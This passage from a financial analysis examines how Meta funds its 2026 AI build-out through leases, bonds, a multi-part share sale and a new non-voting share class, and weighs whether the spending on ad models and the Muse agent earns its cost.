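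The joint ventures account for little of the total, though they get much of the attention in this argument. Hyperion's initial rent is about 3% of Meta's uncommenced leases. The July leases were worth more than five times that rent, and they bind Meta for 18 to 20 years.

Meta publishes the totals for its ordinary leases and purchase contracts every quarter, so it is wrong to call them "hidden". The critics' own figures seem to come from those filings. BTW Media also points out that a lease yet to start is neither current debt nor money already spent. Unlike a bond, which a company must repay even if the project it funded fails, such a lease requires no rent if the landlord never finishes the building.

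Meta could disclose more. In 2023 it published a year-by-year schedule of its purchase commitments. By its March 2026 filing the total was 12 times as large, but Meta gave only the amounts due in 2026 and 2027. Unlike Amazon, Meta does not split its leases that have not yet started by year, according to Sean. BTW Media complains that Meta gives no figure for the power or the number of chips behind the leases, so an investor can't tell whether the total rose because Meta secured more capacity, paid higher prices or accepted longer terms.

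Defenders of the spending also point out that the payments stretch over decades. If Meta's $355.7 billion of leases last 20 years on average, the rent will be about $18 billion a year once all of them have begun. Meta could afford that, as it is 13% of the $133 billion of operating cash flow the company produced in the four quarters to September 2026. But discounted at 6%, as it would be on a balance sheet, the rent is worth about $200 billion today, or somewhat less because many of the leases start years from now. On these assumptions, the leases are worth roughly twice Meta's long-term debt, which was about $81 billion at the end of September.

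Meta gets something useful for its money, which separates it from a company that borrows to cover losses. This is the last part of the defence, and it is weakest in a glut, when Meta would owe the same rent on a less valuable building.

The leases are much like debt, though Meta discloses them. The guarantees come closest to being hidden. Most of the purchase commitments are better described as future spending that Meta can no longer avoid.

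### What Meta could get out of

If demand for AI fell, Meta's options would differ from one kind of contract to another.

| Contract | What Meta could do |
|---|---|
| Servers and network equipment on order | It can't cancel, but it could use the equipment elsewhere or resell it, probably at a loss |
| Fixed contracts for other companies' clouds | It can't cancel, and resale would depend on the terms |
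| The extra cloud contract of up to $14.7 billion | It would owe less if the provider sold the capacity to other customers |
| Ordinary data-centre leases | It would owe rent after handover, but could look for a subtenant or sell the computing capacity |
| Leases from the Hyperion and El Paso ventures | It could leave after four years and might have to pay under the guarantee |
| Renewable energy contracts with no minimum volume | It pays only for what it buys |

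Meta doesn't publish the terms of individual contracts, so some of the ordinary leases may have exit terms that outsiders don't know about. A landlord might also accept a payment to end a lease early, particularly if another tenant was waiting.

Most of these ways out would also help Meta less in a glut. For example, the provider of the extra cloud capacity would find no other buyers, so Meta could owe the full $14.7 billion.

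Suppliers have sometimes wanted financial security as well as a signed contract. Early in 2026, Meta set aside $5 billion to be held in escrow under a multi-year purchase agreement. A third party keeps the money until Meta has met its obligations, and Meta can't spend it on anything else in the meantime.

Meta can most easily cut spending on what it hasn't yet ordered. Analysts expect about $210 billion of capex in 2027, and Meta had $121.4 billion of purchase commitments due that year, some of them for cloud services and energy that don't count as capex. That left roughly $90 billion or more of the expected spending that Meta could still have cancelled in October 2026 without breaking a contract. Cancelling all of it would have brought 2027 capex below its 2026 level. But the commitments due in 2027 had risen by $34 billion in the second quarter and by $40 billion in the third, and each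 new contract leaves Meta less room to cut.

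## Borrowing and selling shares to pay for it

In the first half of 2025, Meta spent $22.9 billion buying back its own shares. In the first half of 2026 it bought none and borrowed $24.9 billion. *Meta, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that buybacks had not resumed by the end of September, compared with $26.2 billion of buybacks in the first nine months of 2025.

In a buyback, a company returns spare cash to shareholders by buying its shares on the market and canceling them, so each remaining share is a claim on slightly more of the business. Buybacks also offset the new shares Meta pays its employees. At $625 a share, the second quarter's share-based pay was worth about 12 million shares, and Meta withheld roughly 7 million of them to cover tax. On those rough figures, pay alone now adds a little over 20 million shares a year, about 0.8% of the total.

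Meta did keep its dividend. In May Meta (2026) declared another quarterly payment of $0.525 a share, which costs about $5.4 billion a year.

### What lenders asked for

Meta's long-term debt rose from $58.7 billion at the end of 2025 to $83.7 billion at the end of June, almost entirely because of one bond sale in April. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026) reported that nearly all of the sale's six parts carried higher risk premiums than Meta's previous sale, in October 2025. The risk premium is the extra yield investors want over a government bond of the same length. Orders for the $25 billion of bonds peaked at $96 billion, compared with about $125 billion for the $30 billion sold in October.

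In November Meta borrowed another $15 billion through a five-part dollar bond sale, according to Reuters' *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale* (2026). The premium on the 30-year bonds was 2.2 percentage points, nearly 0.9 points more than in April, according to 金融界's *Meta拟发行150亿美元跨境债 认购订单达发行规模3.9倍* (2026). That is a rise of about two-thirds in six months. The only source found for the yields is an automatically generated brief, DoNews' *Meta发行150亿美元优先票据，AI融资成本上升* (2026), which gives a range of 5.85% to 7.5%.

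A day later Meta sold its first bonds in euros. Rijo (2026), in *Meta borrows €9bn in euros, at up to 6.4% until 2065*, puts the yields at 4.3% to 6.4% and the interest at about €479 million a year. Investors ordered €53 billion of the bonds, beating the European record of €31 billion held by the brewer AB InBev since 2016, according to 정 (2026), in *메타, 미·유럽서 잇따라 회사채 발행⋯34조원 조달*. The two November sales together raised about $25 billion.

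Meta's credit ratings are high. According to Cape Fear Advisors, they are AA- from S&P and Aa3 from Moody's, each agency's fourth-highest grade. But 정 reported that S&P had lowered its outlook on Meta's rating from stable to negative because AI spending might weaken the company's cash flow. A negative outlook means the agency may cut the rating later.

The premium is more informative than the size of the order books. Investors often order more bonds than they want when they expect to receive only part of their order, and a high yield attracts orders by itself. 정 attributed the euro record partly to the yield.

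The higher premium costs Meta little. Even if all $15 billion of the dollar bonds carried the extra 0.9 percentage points, Meta would pay an additional $135 million a year. Interest on both November sales comes to perhaps $1.4 billion to $1.7 billion a year, or about 1% of Meta's operating cash flow.

Part of the increase probably had nothing to do with Meta. 金融界 described a burst of bond sales by AI companies in the preceding days and said buyers had been asking all such borrowers to pay more since April. But investors also charged Meta 1.4 times what they charged Alphabet, its closest rival, to borrow in euros, according to the headline of Ehsan (2026). Alphabet's cloud business may be one reason for the difference.

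### The October share plan

On 26 October, between the two rounds of borrowing, Meta announced a three-part plan for its first sale of new stock since 2013, according to *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI* (Hoffman, 2026).

Meta priced the first part, 40 million ordinary Class A shares, at $625 each, or $25 billion. Investors have paid for them, but Meta hasn't received the money, because it used forward sale agreements. According to EconoTimes, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs arranged to supply the 40 million shares, borrowing existing ones where necessary, and investors bought those. By 19 November 2027 Meta must issue 40 million new shares to the banks, which can use them to return what they borrowed, and Meta will then get about $24.9 billion. This lets Meta fix the price in 2026 but wait to issue new shares until it wants the cash. The fixed price will help Meta if the shares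 have fallen by then, say to $400, but if they have risen to $900, it will have sold them too cheaply.

The second part is $12.5 billion of mandatory convertible preferred stock. These shares pay a fixed dividend and must convert into common shares on a set date, so Meta never has to repay the $12.5 billion in cash. Meta sold them as 250 million depositary shares at $50 each, with each representing a twentieth of a preferred share. Meta also planned to give the underwriters an option to buy 37.5 million more, worth about $1.9 billion.

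The third part is only a plan, under which Meta may sell up to $60 billion of new non-voting Class C shares from the first quarter of 2027. It would use an at-the-market programme, selling the shares gradually on the exchange at the market price. Meta had not agreed terms with anyone when it announced the programme, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Launches $35 Billion Stock Offerings, Outlines Up to $60 Billion More* (2026), and it could end up selling far less.

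The plan began at $95 billion and grew to $97.5 billion when Meta enlarged the Class A sale. Only the $12.5 billion for the preferred shares should have reached Meta by early December.

The next table estimates how much each part would dilute existing shareholders. It starts from about 2.57 billion diluted shares, including shares Meta expects to give employees, and assumes a share price of $625 throughout.

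| Part | Amount | Position in early December 2026 | New shares | Increase in share count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A shares | $25 billion | Sold to investors; cash due by November 2027 | 40 million | 1.6% |
| Mandatory convertible preferred stock | $12.5 billion | Sold; converts later | 20 million | 0.8% |
| Class C shares | Up to $60 billion | Planned for 2027, terms open | 96 million | 3.7% |
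| All three | Up to $97.5 billion | | 156 million | 6.1% |

Someone who owned 1% of Meta before the plan would own 0.94% once it was complete. Profit would have to rise by about 6% for earnings per share to stay the same.

Only the figure in the first row is fixed. In most issues of this kind, holders of the preferred stock receive fewer common shares if the share price rises. If Meta's preferred stock follows this pattern, a 25% rise might reduce the number of common shares from 20 million to 16 million. The Class C figure varies most, because Meta would need to sell 120 million shares to raise $60 billion at $500 each, but only 75 million at $800.

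Meta also plans to give every shareholder one Class C share for each share they hold in January 2027. This will double the share count, so the price of each share should roughly halve. Meta would then need to sell about 192 million Class C shares to raise $60 billion. With more than 5 billion shares in total, the dilution would still be 3.7%.

Meta spent $26.2 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2025, enough to buy 42 million shares at $625 each. The Class A sale alone adds almost that many shares.

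### How investors took the share sale

Investors ordered about five times as many Class A shares as Meta offered, according to 杨's *Meta 250亿美元股票发行获5倍超额认购*, a Chinese report citing Bloomberg. More than half the shares went to existing shareholders and long-term investors, and the 15 largest buyers took about 70%. Orders for the preferred stock were also several times the amount offered.

The price was 2.7% below the previous Friday's close, a small discount for such a large sale. But the shares had already fallen 9% in four trading days. Griffin (2026), in *Meta Platforms (NASDAQ:META) COO Javier Olivan Sells 946 Shares of Stock*, recorded a sale at $707.20 on 19 October, and the discount implies a close of about $642 on 23 October. Meta's results, the New Mexico penalty and the news of the Class C shares all came in those days, so it isn't possible to separate their effects. At $707.20,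 Meta could have raised the same $25 billion with 35 million shares instead of 40 million.

The shares fell 1.9% on the day of the announcement, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom could buy Meta shares* (2026), and closed the next day at $620, below the offer price. By 30 November they were back at about $631, roughly 1% above the offer price. MarketWatch also quoted Ralph Schackart, an analyst at William Blair, who expected Meta's AI business to become profitable eventually but thought investors would stay wary of further fundraising.

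### Suppliers as shareholders

Meta's chip suppliers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom told the company they were interested in buying up to $5 billion of the Class A shares. This wasn't binding, so they could have bought fewer shares or none. The next day Meta said that Nvidia planned to invest $3 billion and AMD $1 billion, according to *Nvidia, AMD to buy $4B in Meta shares* (Deutscher, 2026). Deutscher inferred that Broadcom would invest the remaining $1 billion. Nvidia's investment was part of a wider partnership under which Meta will buy more of its processors and networking equipment.

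Critics object that suppliers in this position are funding their own customer. Suppose a chipmaker buys $3 billion of Meta's shares and Meta spends the $3 billion on its chips. The chipmaker reports $3 billion of sales and gets its cash back, less the cost of making the chips, but neither company has received any outside money. Devon Coombs, who teaches finance at Santa Clara University, told MarketWatch that investors need to know how much reported revenue comes from independent demand and how much from spending that companies in the same group support. If many deals worked this way, chip sales could keep rising for a while after real demand had stopped.

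The best reply is that Meta did not need the suppliers' money. Investors ordered five times as many shares as it was selling, so it could have sold the suppliers' part to someone else. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the three companies had offered to buy at the same price and on the same terms as everyone else. The amount is also small: $5 billion covers about 13 days of Meta's 2026 capex. Because these are forward sales, the money stays with the banks until Meta settles the agreements, possibly as late as November 2027. That money can't have paid for any chips Meta bought in 2026.

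Cape Fear Advisors goes further and calls circular financing ordinary, since a supplier that lets a customer pay next month is lending it money. That is true but doesn't quite answer Coombs, who was asking about scale and disclosure. A month's credit also doesn't depend on the customer's share price, but AMD now has a stake in Meta, so if Meta cut its orders, AMD would lose sales and probably also money on its Meta shares. The risk is minor because the stake is $1 billion, and the AMD shares that Meta can earn by placing orders are a much larger incentive than the stake.

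The supplier purchases are poor evidence that Meta lacked willing investors. They show that chipmakers will pay something to keep a large customer spending, so their sales figures may overstate demand.

### Shares without votes

Zuckerberg controls about 60.6% of Meta's votes, mostly through Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. His percentage falls slightly when Meta sells Class A shares, which carry one vote each, but not when it sells Class C shares.

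*Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Zuckerberg told a special committee of independent directors that he would not support a large share sale that reduced his voting power. The committee met 33 times over eight months before agreeing to the new class of shares. Other shareholders had no say, because companies belonging to Zuckerberg held 56.1% of the votes and approved the change in writing, without a meeting (Meta, *Schedule 14C*, 2026). The change takes effect on 19 January 2027.

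Yet Zuckerberg's majority is in little danger. If 315.8 million Class B shares carry 56.1% of the votes, there are about 5.6 billion votes in all. The October sale of Class A shares will reduce his share of the votes from 60.6% to about 60.2%. Even if Meta sold $300 billion of Class A shares at $625, he would keep nearly 56%. Meta would have to sell roughly $750 billion of them at that price to push him below half.

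The new shares may matter more for what Zuckerberg can sell. He will receive one Class C share for each share he owns, so half of his economic stake in Meta will carry no votes. Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026) sets out the limits he has accepted on selling these shares. He can sell 20% of them freely. For each of the other 80% that he sells, he must generally give up a voting share or convert a ten-vote share into a one-vote share. This restriction lifts on another 2.5% of the original total for every quarter he stays in a full-time leadership role, so it disappears after eight years in such a role.

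If all of Zuckerberg's votes come from Class B shares, he holds about 341 million shares, or roughly 13% of the company. By 2035 he could sell every Class C share from the January distribution and still have about 60% of the votes with an economic stake of less than 7%, before allowing for other share sales. The usual defence of founder control is that a founder with a lot of money in the company will look after it, but this becomes less convincing as the stake shrinks.

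Another, more immediate reason was a California ballot measure proposing a one-time 5% tax on billionaires. Almazora (2026) reported in *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow* that Zuckerberg was considering leaving the state. The freely saleable Class C shares would let him pay such a tax without losing votes. In return, he agreed to live in California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters, for eight years. At $625 a share, the Class C shares would be worth about $21 billion and a 5% tax on his Meta stake would be about $11 billion, so he would have ample money left even after paying tax on the sale.

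The loss of a vote means little in practice for outside shareholders, because Zuckerberg could already outvote them. They can't stop the building programme at a shareholder meeting, but they can refuse to buy new shares or demand a lower price, and that matters more to Meta now than it did when the company was buying shares back.

### Why sell shares with $82 billion in hand?

At the end of September, Meta had $82.45 billion in cash and securities, slightly more than its long-term debt of $80.92 billion, according to Reuters' *Meta launches US$35B stock offering to fund AI expansion* (2026). The committee wrote in the October filing that Meta had enough money for its current needs, but that it wanted to raise more "before competitors saturate various funding options". It named Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI as companies drawing on the same investors.

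The sum looks less adequate beside what Meta expects to spend. The next calculation assumes capex of $140 billion in 2026 and $210 billion in 2027, the latter being what analysts expect. It also assumes that operating cash flow in the fourth quarter of 2026 matches the $36.2 billion of a year earlier, and that operating cash flow in 2027 is 20% higher than the $133 billion of the four quarters to September 2026. Dividends and the tax Meta pays on employees' stock are assumed to stay at their second-quarter level.

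| | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Cash and securities at the end of September 2026 | 82.5 |
| Free cash flow, fourth quarter of 2026 | −18.0 |
| Free cash flow, 2027 | −50.3 |
| Dividends and tax on employees' stock, five quarters | −28.2 |
| **Balance at the end of 2027 without new money** | **−14.0** |
| November bonds | +25.0 |
| Preferred stock | +12.5 |
| Class A shares, when the forward agreements settle | +24.9 |
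| **Balance at the end of 2027 with new money** | **48.4** |

On these assumptions, Meta would have used up its cash before the end of 2027 if it had raised nothing in October and November. With the new money, it would still have $48 billion. That would fall to about $19 billion if operating cash flow grew by only 9% in 2027, as it did in the third quarter, and capex reached the $225 billion that S&P expects. The calculation leaves out bonds that come due, and large legal penalties could reduce the balance further.

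Analysts expect capex of $227 billion in 2028. If operating cash flow rose another 20%, Meta would be about $58 billion short that year after dividends and tax, more than the $48 billion it would have left. The $60 billion Class C programme would roughly cover the shortfall. Meta could also borrow, cut the dividend or spend less.

There is a good case that all this was prudent. Companies get better terms when they raise money before they need it, and $82 billion is not a large reserve against $140 billion of yearly capex in such an uncertain industry. Meta also began planning well before the third quarter's negative free cash flow. The committee finished eight months of work in October, so it must have begun around February. Rijo reported that in May the board saw forecasts that Meta would have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, starting as early as that autumn.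 Meta's management had therefore known about the coming cash shortfall for at least two months when ZeroHedge asked its question in July.

The same forecasts are the strongest evidence of strain, because a company that expects to need hundreds of billions from outsiders is no longer paying for its plans from its own business, even if it starts raising the money early. Selling shares is also expensive for existing owners if Meta is right about AI, because they permanently give up part of the profits, whereas lenders receive only interest. Meta may have preferred shares because it could not borrow everything it needed without losing its credit rating. S&P's negative outlook, which came even with a large share sale under way, suggests this limit was real.

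The terms so far suggest that Meta can still raise as much money as it wants, but at a rising cost. Ryan Lee of the fund company Direxion told MarketWatch that money, like chips, was becoming scarce for the hyperscalers. If that continues, Meta is safer for having gone to investors in 2026. With the $62 billion from the preferred stock, the November bonds and the forward agreements, Meta is unlikely to have to cut its orders in 2027 for lack of cash, unless its advertising business weakens badly.

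## What the spending has earned

Meta's investors could put their money elsewhere, so the $140 billion or so of assets that Meta is buying in 2026 must earn back their cost and a return on top. If everything lasts six years and investors want 10% a year, the assets have to bring in about $32 billion a year after electricity, staff and other running costs. The formula is the one a bank uses to set mortgage payments:

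Yearly return needed = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Here r is the yearly return investors want and n is the number of years the assets last. With r at 0.10 and n at 6, the answer is 23% of the cost, or $32.1 billion. In the first year, $14.0 billion of that is the investors' 10% return, and the other $18.1 billion pays back part of the $140 billion cost.

The right-hand column uses the same assumption as the earlier depreciation estimate, that buildings and other long-lived assets make up 40% of the spending and last 20 years.

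| Life of the equipment | Return needed if everything lasts that long | Return needed if $56 billion of it lasts 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $32.1 billion | $25.9 billion |
| 5.5 years | $34.3 billion | $27.2 billion |
| 4 years | $44.2 billion | $33.1 billion |
| 3 years | $56.3 billion | $40.4 billion |

The cost of capital matters less than the life of the chips. Lowering it from 10% to 8% would reduce the $25.9 billion only to $23.9 billion.

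Most of Meta's revenue comes from advertising. Its cost of revenue is about 19% of its revenue, so it might keep 80 cents of each extra dollar that advertisers pay. To reach the target of $26 billion a year, it would need about $32 billion a year in extra advertising revenue, or 13% of what it was earning in the third quarter at an annual rate. Meta would have to earn 13% more than it would have without the 2026 purchases, which is much harder than earning 13% more than last year. The 2027 purchases will need to return about another $39 billion a year if Meta spends the $210 billion that analysts expect.

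### Advertising growth in 2026

| Growth from a year earlier | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 33% | 28% | 26% |
| Total revenue at constant exchange rates | 29% | 27% | 26% |
| Number of ads shown | 19% | 14% | 10% |
| Average price per ad | 12% | 12% | 14% |

Revenue growth slowed by seven percentage points between the first and third quarters, but by only three points at constant exchange rates. A weaker dollar had made foreign revenue look larger early in the year.

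The mix of ad volume and price changed more, as growth in the number of ads almost halved and prices rose faster. Meta's apps had only about 3% more daily users than a year earlier, so most of the extra ads came from people spending more time in the apps and from Meta showing more ads. Some of these ads were in places that used to have few or none, such as Threads and the Status page in WhatsApp, and opening up new places for ads doesn't take billions of dollars' worth of chips.

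Meta credited the higher prices to more effective ads and a healthier economy than in the same quarter of 2025, according to AlphaSense's *Meta Platforms Inc Earnings*, a summary of the October call. In July, Zuckerberg had told analysts that Meta's advertising business was adding more dollars of revenue than any other company's, "so these AI investments are paying off" (transcript in Meta, 2026). The growth is impressive, but an advertising business with 3.6 billion users would have grown in a good economy anyway.

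### How a larger model raises revenue

An advertiser usually wants a result, such as a sale, and bids for the chance to show an ad. Suppose a shoe shop will pay $20 for each sale. If Meta's model picks people who have a 1% chance of buying, showing the ad once is worth 20 cents to the shop. If a better model finds people with a 1.1% chance, that rises to 22 cents, and the shop can bid 10% more without paying more per sale. Other advertisers can raise their bids for the same reason, so the price per ad goes up.

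Meta also shows more ads because similar models choose the posts and videos people see, and people who like the selection stay longer. On the April earnings call, Meta (2026) credited better ranking with a 10% increase in time spent on Reels, Instagram's short videos. 东方财富网 reported that a single change in the third quarter increased Reels viewing on Instagram by more than 4%. More ads would normally push prices down, but prices rose too, which suggests that advertisers wanted the extra ads.

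*LLaTTE* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta researchers, explains why this takes so much computing power. Meta's system has to rank hundreds of ads within milliseconds, which is too little time to study a person's history closely, so the researchers split the work between two models. A large model processes the person's past actions in advance (up to 5,000 in the experiments) and stores a short summary. When it is time to show an ad, a small model combines the summary with the person's latest actions. The large model does more than 45 times as much computation on the history as the small one.

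Xiong and colleagues also found that each tenfold increase in computing power improved the large model's predictions by roughly the same amount, and that about half of the improvement carried over to the small model that ranks the ads. So if going from 1 unit of computing to 10 improves the predictions by a certain amount, improving them by that amount again takes another 90 units. Each tenfold increase helped more when the researchers gave the model descriptions of what each post or ad was about, and not just its identification number.

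Meta's advertising business can therefore always use more chips, so they need not sit idle. But each additional chip is worth less than the one before, which is a problem if Meta needs to earn 10% a year on every dollar it spends.

### What Meta's tests can and can't show

Meta has regularly published results from its advertising models. A conversion is the action an advertiser pays for, such as a purchase or a sign-up.

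| Published | What Meta changed | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Introduced GEM, its largest advertising model | About 5% more conversions on Instagram and 3% on Facebook's feed |
| January 2026 | Added the two-part system in *LLaTTE* | 4.3% more conversions on Facebook's feed and Reels |
| April 2026 | Improved GEM and a related system | Over 6% higher conversion rate for ads that send people to a web page |
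| April 2026 | Sent promising ad requests to a larger model | 1.6% higher conversion rate on Facebook and Instagram |
| July 2026 | Combined GEM with models that study both ads and ordinary posts | 8.3% more clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook |
| August 2026 | Combined a new version of the two-part system with other model changes | 6% more conversions on Instagram and 3% on Facebook |

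The November figures come from BestMediaInfo's *Inside GEM, Meta’s ads foundation model that boosts conversions* and cover the second quarter of 2025. The August figures come from an engineering post by Meta (2026).

A test like this normally shows one group of people ads chosen by the new model and another group ads chosen by the old one. Both groups use the apps at the same time, so a strong economy or a busy shopping week affects them equally, which makes the test a good way to find out whether the new model is better. But when Meta announces results on earnings calls, it doesn't give the length of the test, the number of people or a margin of error, and a company has little reason to announce the models that failed.

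*LLaTTE* reports that the new system reduced the error in Meta's predictions by 0.25%. The researchers regard a reduction of 0.02% as enough to affect revenue measurably. A later paper, *Data-Efficient Scaling-Law Discovery for Recommendation Systems via Coupled Hyperparameter Scaling* (2026), describes a better way of tuning Meta's advertising models. Across 34 model updates, it reduced the error by 0.66% on average, but the total gain in live use was only 0.36%. The papers measure live gains differently, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they show that the size of an improvement in predictions isn't enough to determine how much revenue it adds.

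More conversions don't necessarily bring Meta more revenue either. An advertiser with a fixed budget may get 15% more sales from Meta without spending more. In a test, that advertiser's money may also shift from the group with the old model to the group with the better one, which makes the gain look larger than it will be once everyone has the new model. The gains in the table overlap, since GEM is involved in several of them, so adding them up would count some improvements more than once.

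The tests also compare two models rather than two levels of spending, which is the comparison investors need. Some of the gains come from better design, which Meta could have had without new data centres. Meta (2026) reported in August that GEM trains on "several thousand" of the latest chips and that its training used four times as much computing as a year earlier. Even at $100,000 per chip, including surrounding equipment, 5,000 chips would cost $500 million, less than half a percent of the 2026 budget. Choosing ads for billions of people must take many more chips than training the models, and Meta doesn't publish that number. Still, the best-documented gains seem to come from a small part of the spending.

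### How much growth would Meta have had anyway?

It is fairer to compare Meta's growth in 2026 with the $72.2 billion it spent in 2025, because much of the equipment it bought in 2026 has barely been used. On the same assumptions (useful lives of six years for equipment and 20 for buildings, and a 10% return for investors), the 2025 purchases need to return about $13 billion a year.

Advertising revenue in the third quarter was 26% higher than a year earlier. The next table shows how much of the increase Meta could attribute to its 2025 spending, depending on how fast revenue would have grown without that spending. The figures are calculated as if the third quarter were typical of the year and, as before, Meta kept 80 cents of each extra dollar of revenue.

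| Advertising growth without the 2025 spending | Extra revenue per year | Amount Meta keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $32 billion | $26 billion |
| 15% | $22 billion | $18 billion |
| 20% | $12 billion | $10 billion |
| 25% | $2 billion | $2 billion |

The spending paid for itself if advertising would have grown by less than about 18% without it. That seems plausible, but no published figure can confirm it.

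 Meta would also need the gain to last as long as the equipment does, while its rivals improve their own advertising systems.

The 2026 budget is nearly twice as large, so it has to earn nearly twice as much. The new products matter so much because, if advertising were the only source of returns, Meta would need a second, larger improvement on top of the first, from a technology in which each step takes ten times the computing power of the last.

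### Muse and its models

Meta uses the name Muse for both its personal agent and the models behind it. The agent, which Meta launched in the United States and Canada, connects to a person's email, calendar and other services and carries out tasks such as shopping. It is separate from Meta AI, the older assistant inside Meta's apps.

*Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people set up Muse in its first month and a half. About a quarter of them, or roughly 2.5 million people, used it on a given day, which is 0.07% of the number who use Meta's apps. Zuckerberg told analysts that Muse was retaining users at more than twice the rate Threads did in its early days. Over a quarter of weekly users shopped with Muse, and their average purchase was above $200.

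Muse Wonder, which Meta released in October, is some way behind the best models. In *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36...*, the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 44 points on an index that combines several tests of ability, compared with 65 for the top-ranked model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Muse Wonder's score doesn't cover Muse Wonder Full, a stronger version. Muse Ember, a smaller model released by early November, scored 36 at about a fiftieth of Muse Wonder's cost per task.

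Neither the agent nor the models had produced revenue that outsiders could see. EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026) noted that Meta had not reported whether Muse earned anything. The basic agent is free. Zuckerberg plans to take a commission from shops on purchases that Muse arranges, and to charge businesses and heavy users for subscriptions. Meta also launched a subscription called Meta One in July, with extra AI features in its apps and several price levels to come. Revenue from Meta One falls under the apps' non-advertising revenue, which was only about $0.4 billion higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, while advertising revenue grew by $13 billion.

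*Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg expects Muse eventually to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps, which earn hundreds of dollars per user each year in the United States. Commissions alone would be unlikely to match that. If a quarter of users made one $200 purchase a month and Meta took 5%, each shopper would bring in $120 a year, but the average across all users would be only $30. At that rate, Muse would need more than 860 million users to earn the $26 billion that the 2026 budget requires, even if it cost nothing to run. With subscriptions at $20 a month, a typical price for a paid assistant, it would need about 108 million subscribers to earn the same amount.

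Muse is also expensive to run. Zuckerberg's target is a more than tenfold gain in efficiency within a year, and AlphaSense lists three ways Meta hopes to reach it: running tasks when chips would otherwise be idle, using smaller models, and using less computation per answer. The savings multiply, so if each method halved the cost, Muse would cost an eighth as much to run.

A tenfold gain looks achievable, since Ember already does a task for a fiftieth of what Wonder costs. But Zuckerberg said that Wonder had improved Muse's answers and made people use it more, so Meta would probably lose some of both by moving everyone to a weaker model. Meta's income of $30 a year per user covers at most $2.50 a month in costs. If a user costs $25 a month today, a tenfold gain would only bring Muse to break-even. Meta hasn't published the actual cost.

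Some evidence points to savings elsewhere. Li said in October that Muse models had cut the cost of analysing each post or ad by more than 80% and did the job better than the older systems. EconoTimes noted that these results came from offline tests, and that Meta did not say whether it had saved money in live operation.

### Muse and the share price

Meta's shares rose 31%, from a close of about $539 on the day after the July results to $707 on 19 October. This added more than $400 billion to the company's market value, though Meta had not reported any revenue from its new products.

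The timing suggests that Muse contributed a lot to the rise in September. Meta released the agent early that month, and Zuckerberg said it was at the top of the App Store almost every day. On 23 September, Meta held its annual product conference, where it had promised news about its AI glasses. The August settlement with the states may also have helped, because it replaced an open-ended legal risk with a known cost. None of this proves what investors were thinking, and shares in other AI companies may have moved for reasons unrelated to Meta.

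The shares then fell 9% in four trading days around the October results, probably wiping out the 5.7% gain for the year that Veiga had reported. Besides the New Mexico penalty and the new share class, investors had just learned that their favourite new product was too costly to offer to most of the world and might not add to revenue until 2027.

### The argument over returns

Sceptics start with costs, which have grown faster than revenue in every quarter of 2026, rising 35%, 55% and 68% from a year earlier. Without the large legal and severance charges, costs rose 35%, 42% and 36%, still faster than revenue. S&P Global reported that investors were worried in April about the scale of the spending, how long it would last and what it would return. Meta also lacks cloud revenue comparable to that of the other hyperscalers.

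Some of the large figures that Meta gives for its AI products don't measure what its AI spending has earned. In July it reported that advertisers were spending at a rate of over $75 billion a year through Advantage+, its automated advertising tools. That money is part of Meta's ordinary advertising revenue, and much of it would have reached Meta through the older tools.

Sceptics can also point to Reality Labs, which Meta expects to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 on revenue of less than half a billion dollars a quarter. For years, Zuckerberg was as confident about virtual reality as he is about AI. The comparison is a little unfair, because AI clearly improves Meta's advertising business and headsets never did. But it shows that Zuckerberg will fund a product for a very long time without a return.

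In April, Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked Zuckerberg what he would watch over the next 12 to 24 months to be sure of a healthy return. Zuckerberg called it "a very technical question" (Fortune, 2026). He said he looks first at whether the models are good enough for a great product, then whether the product spreads, and then whether it makes money and becomes more efficient. He had no precise plan for how each product would grow. He left the financial details to Li, but the operator moved on to the next analyst before she added any. In July, Nowak asked which product would show a measurable return first, and Zuckerberg said he expected meaningful growth in all of them.

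His answer describes how Facebook and Instagram grew, and it would be strange to demand monthly profit targets for a product that doesn't exist yet. But it includes no result that would lead Meta to stop. A good model with many users passes the first two stages no matter how much money it loses, and the third stage has no date.

Defenders reply that Meta can afford to wait. It still earns nearly $23 billion in operating income a quarter before unusual charges, and any chips that Muse doesn't need can go to advertising. Li told analysts in April that Meta had repeatedly underestimated how much computing power it would need. She added in July that spare capacity had proved extremely valuable when Meta used it to expand Reels. Meta is also trying to stay flexible by securing land and power for 2028 but waiting until closer to the time to decide on servers.

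They also argue that Meta would be worse off if it didn't build its own models. In July, Ken Gawrelski of Wells Fargo asked why Meta couldn't rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Zuckerberg replied that they were weaker than the best closed ones and that it was risky to depend on what other companies chose to release. He thought Meta needed control of its models just as it had needed control of its data centres and software. Google's rationing of Gemini and Meta's rising bills for other companies' models support his view.

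This is a good argument for having a capable model, but it doesn't settle how much Meta should spend on one. A model somewhat behind the leaders would protect Meta against a supplier that raised its prices or cut off access, and by Artificial Analysis' scores that is roughly what Meta has. Catching up with the leaders would cost more, and Meta has to justify that extra spending with revenue from Muse and business customers. Management told investors in October that the new AI businesses could begin to contribute in 2027. If they are still earning little at the end of that year, the servers Meta bought in 2026 will already have used up about a quarter of their expected life.

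## Whether the strain has spread to other companies

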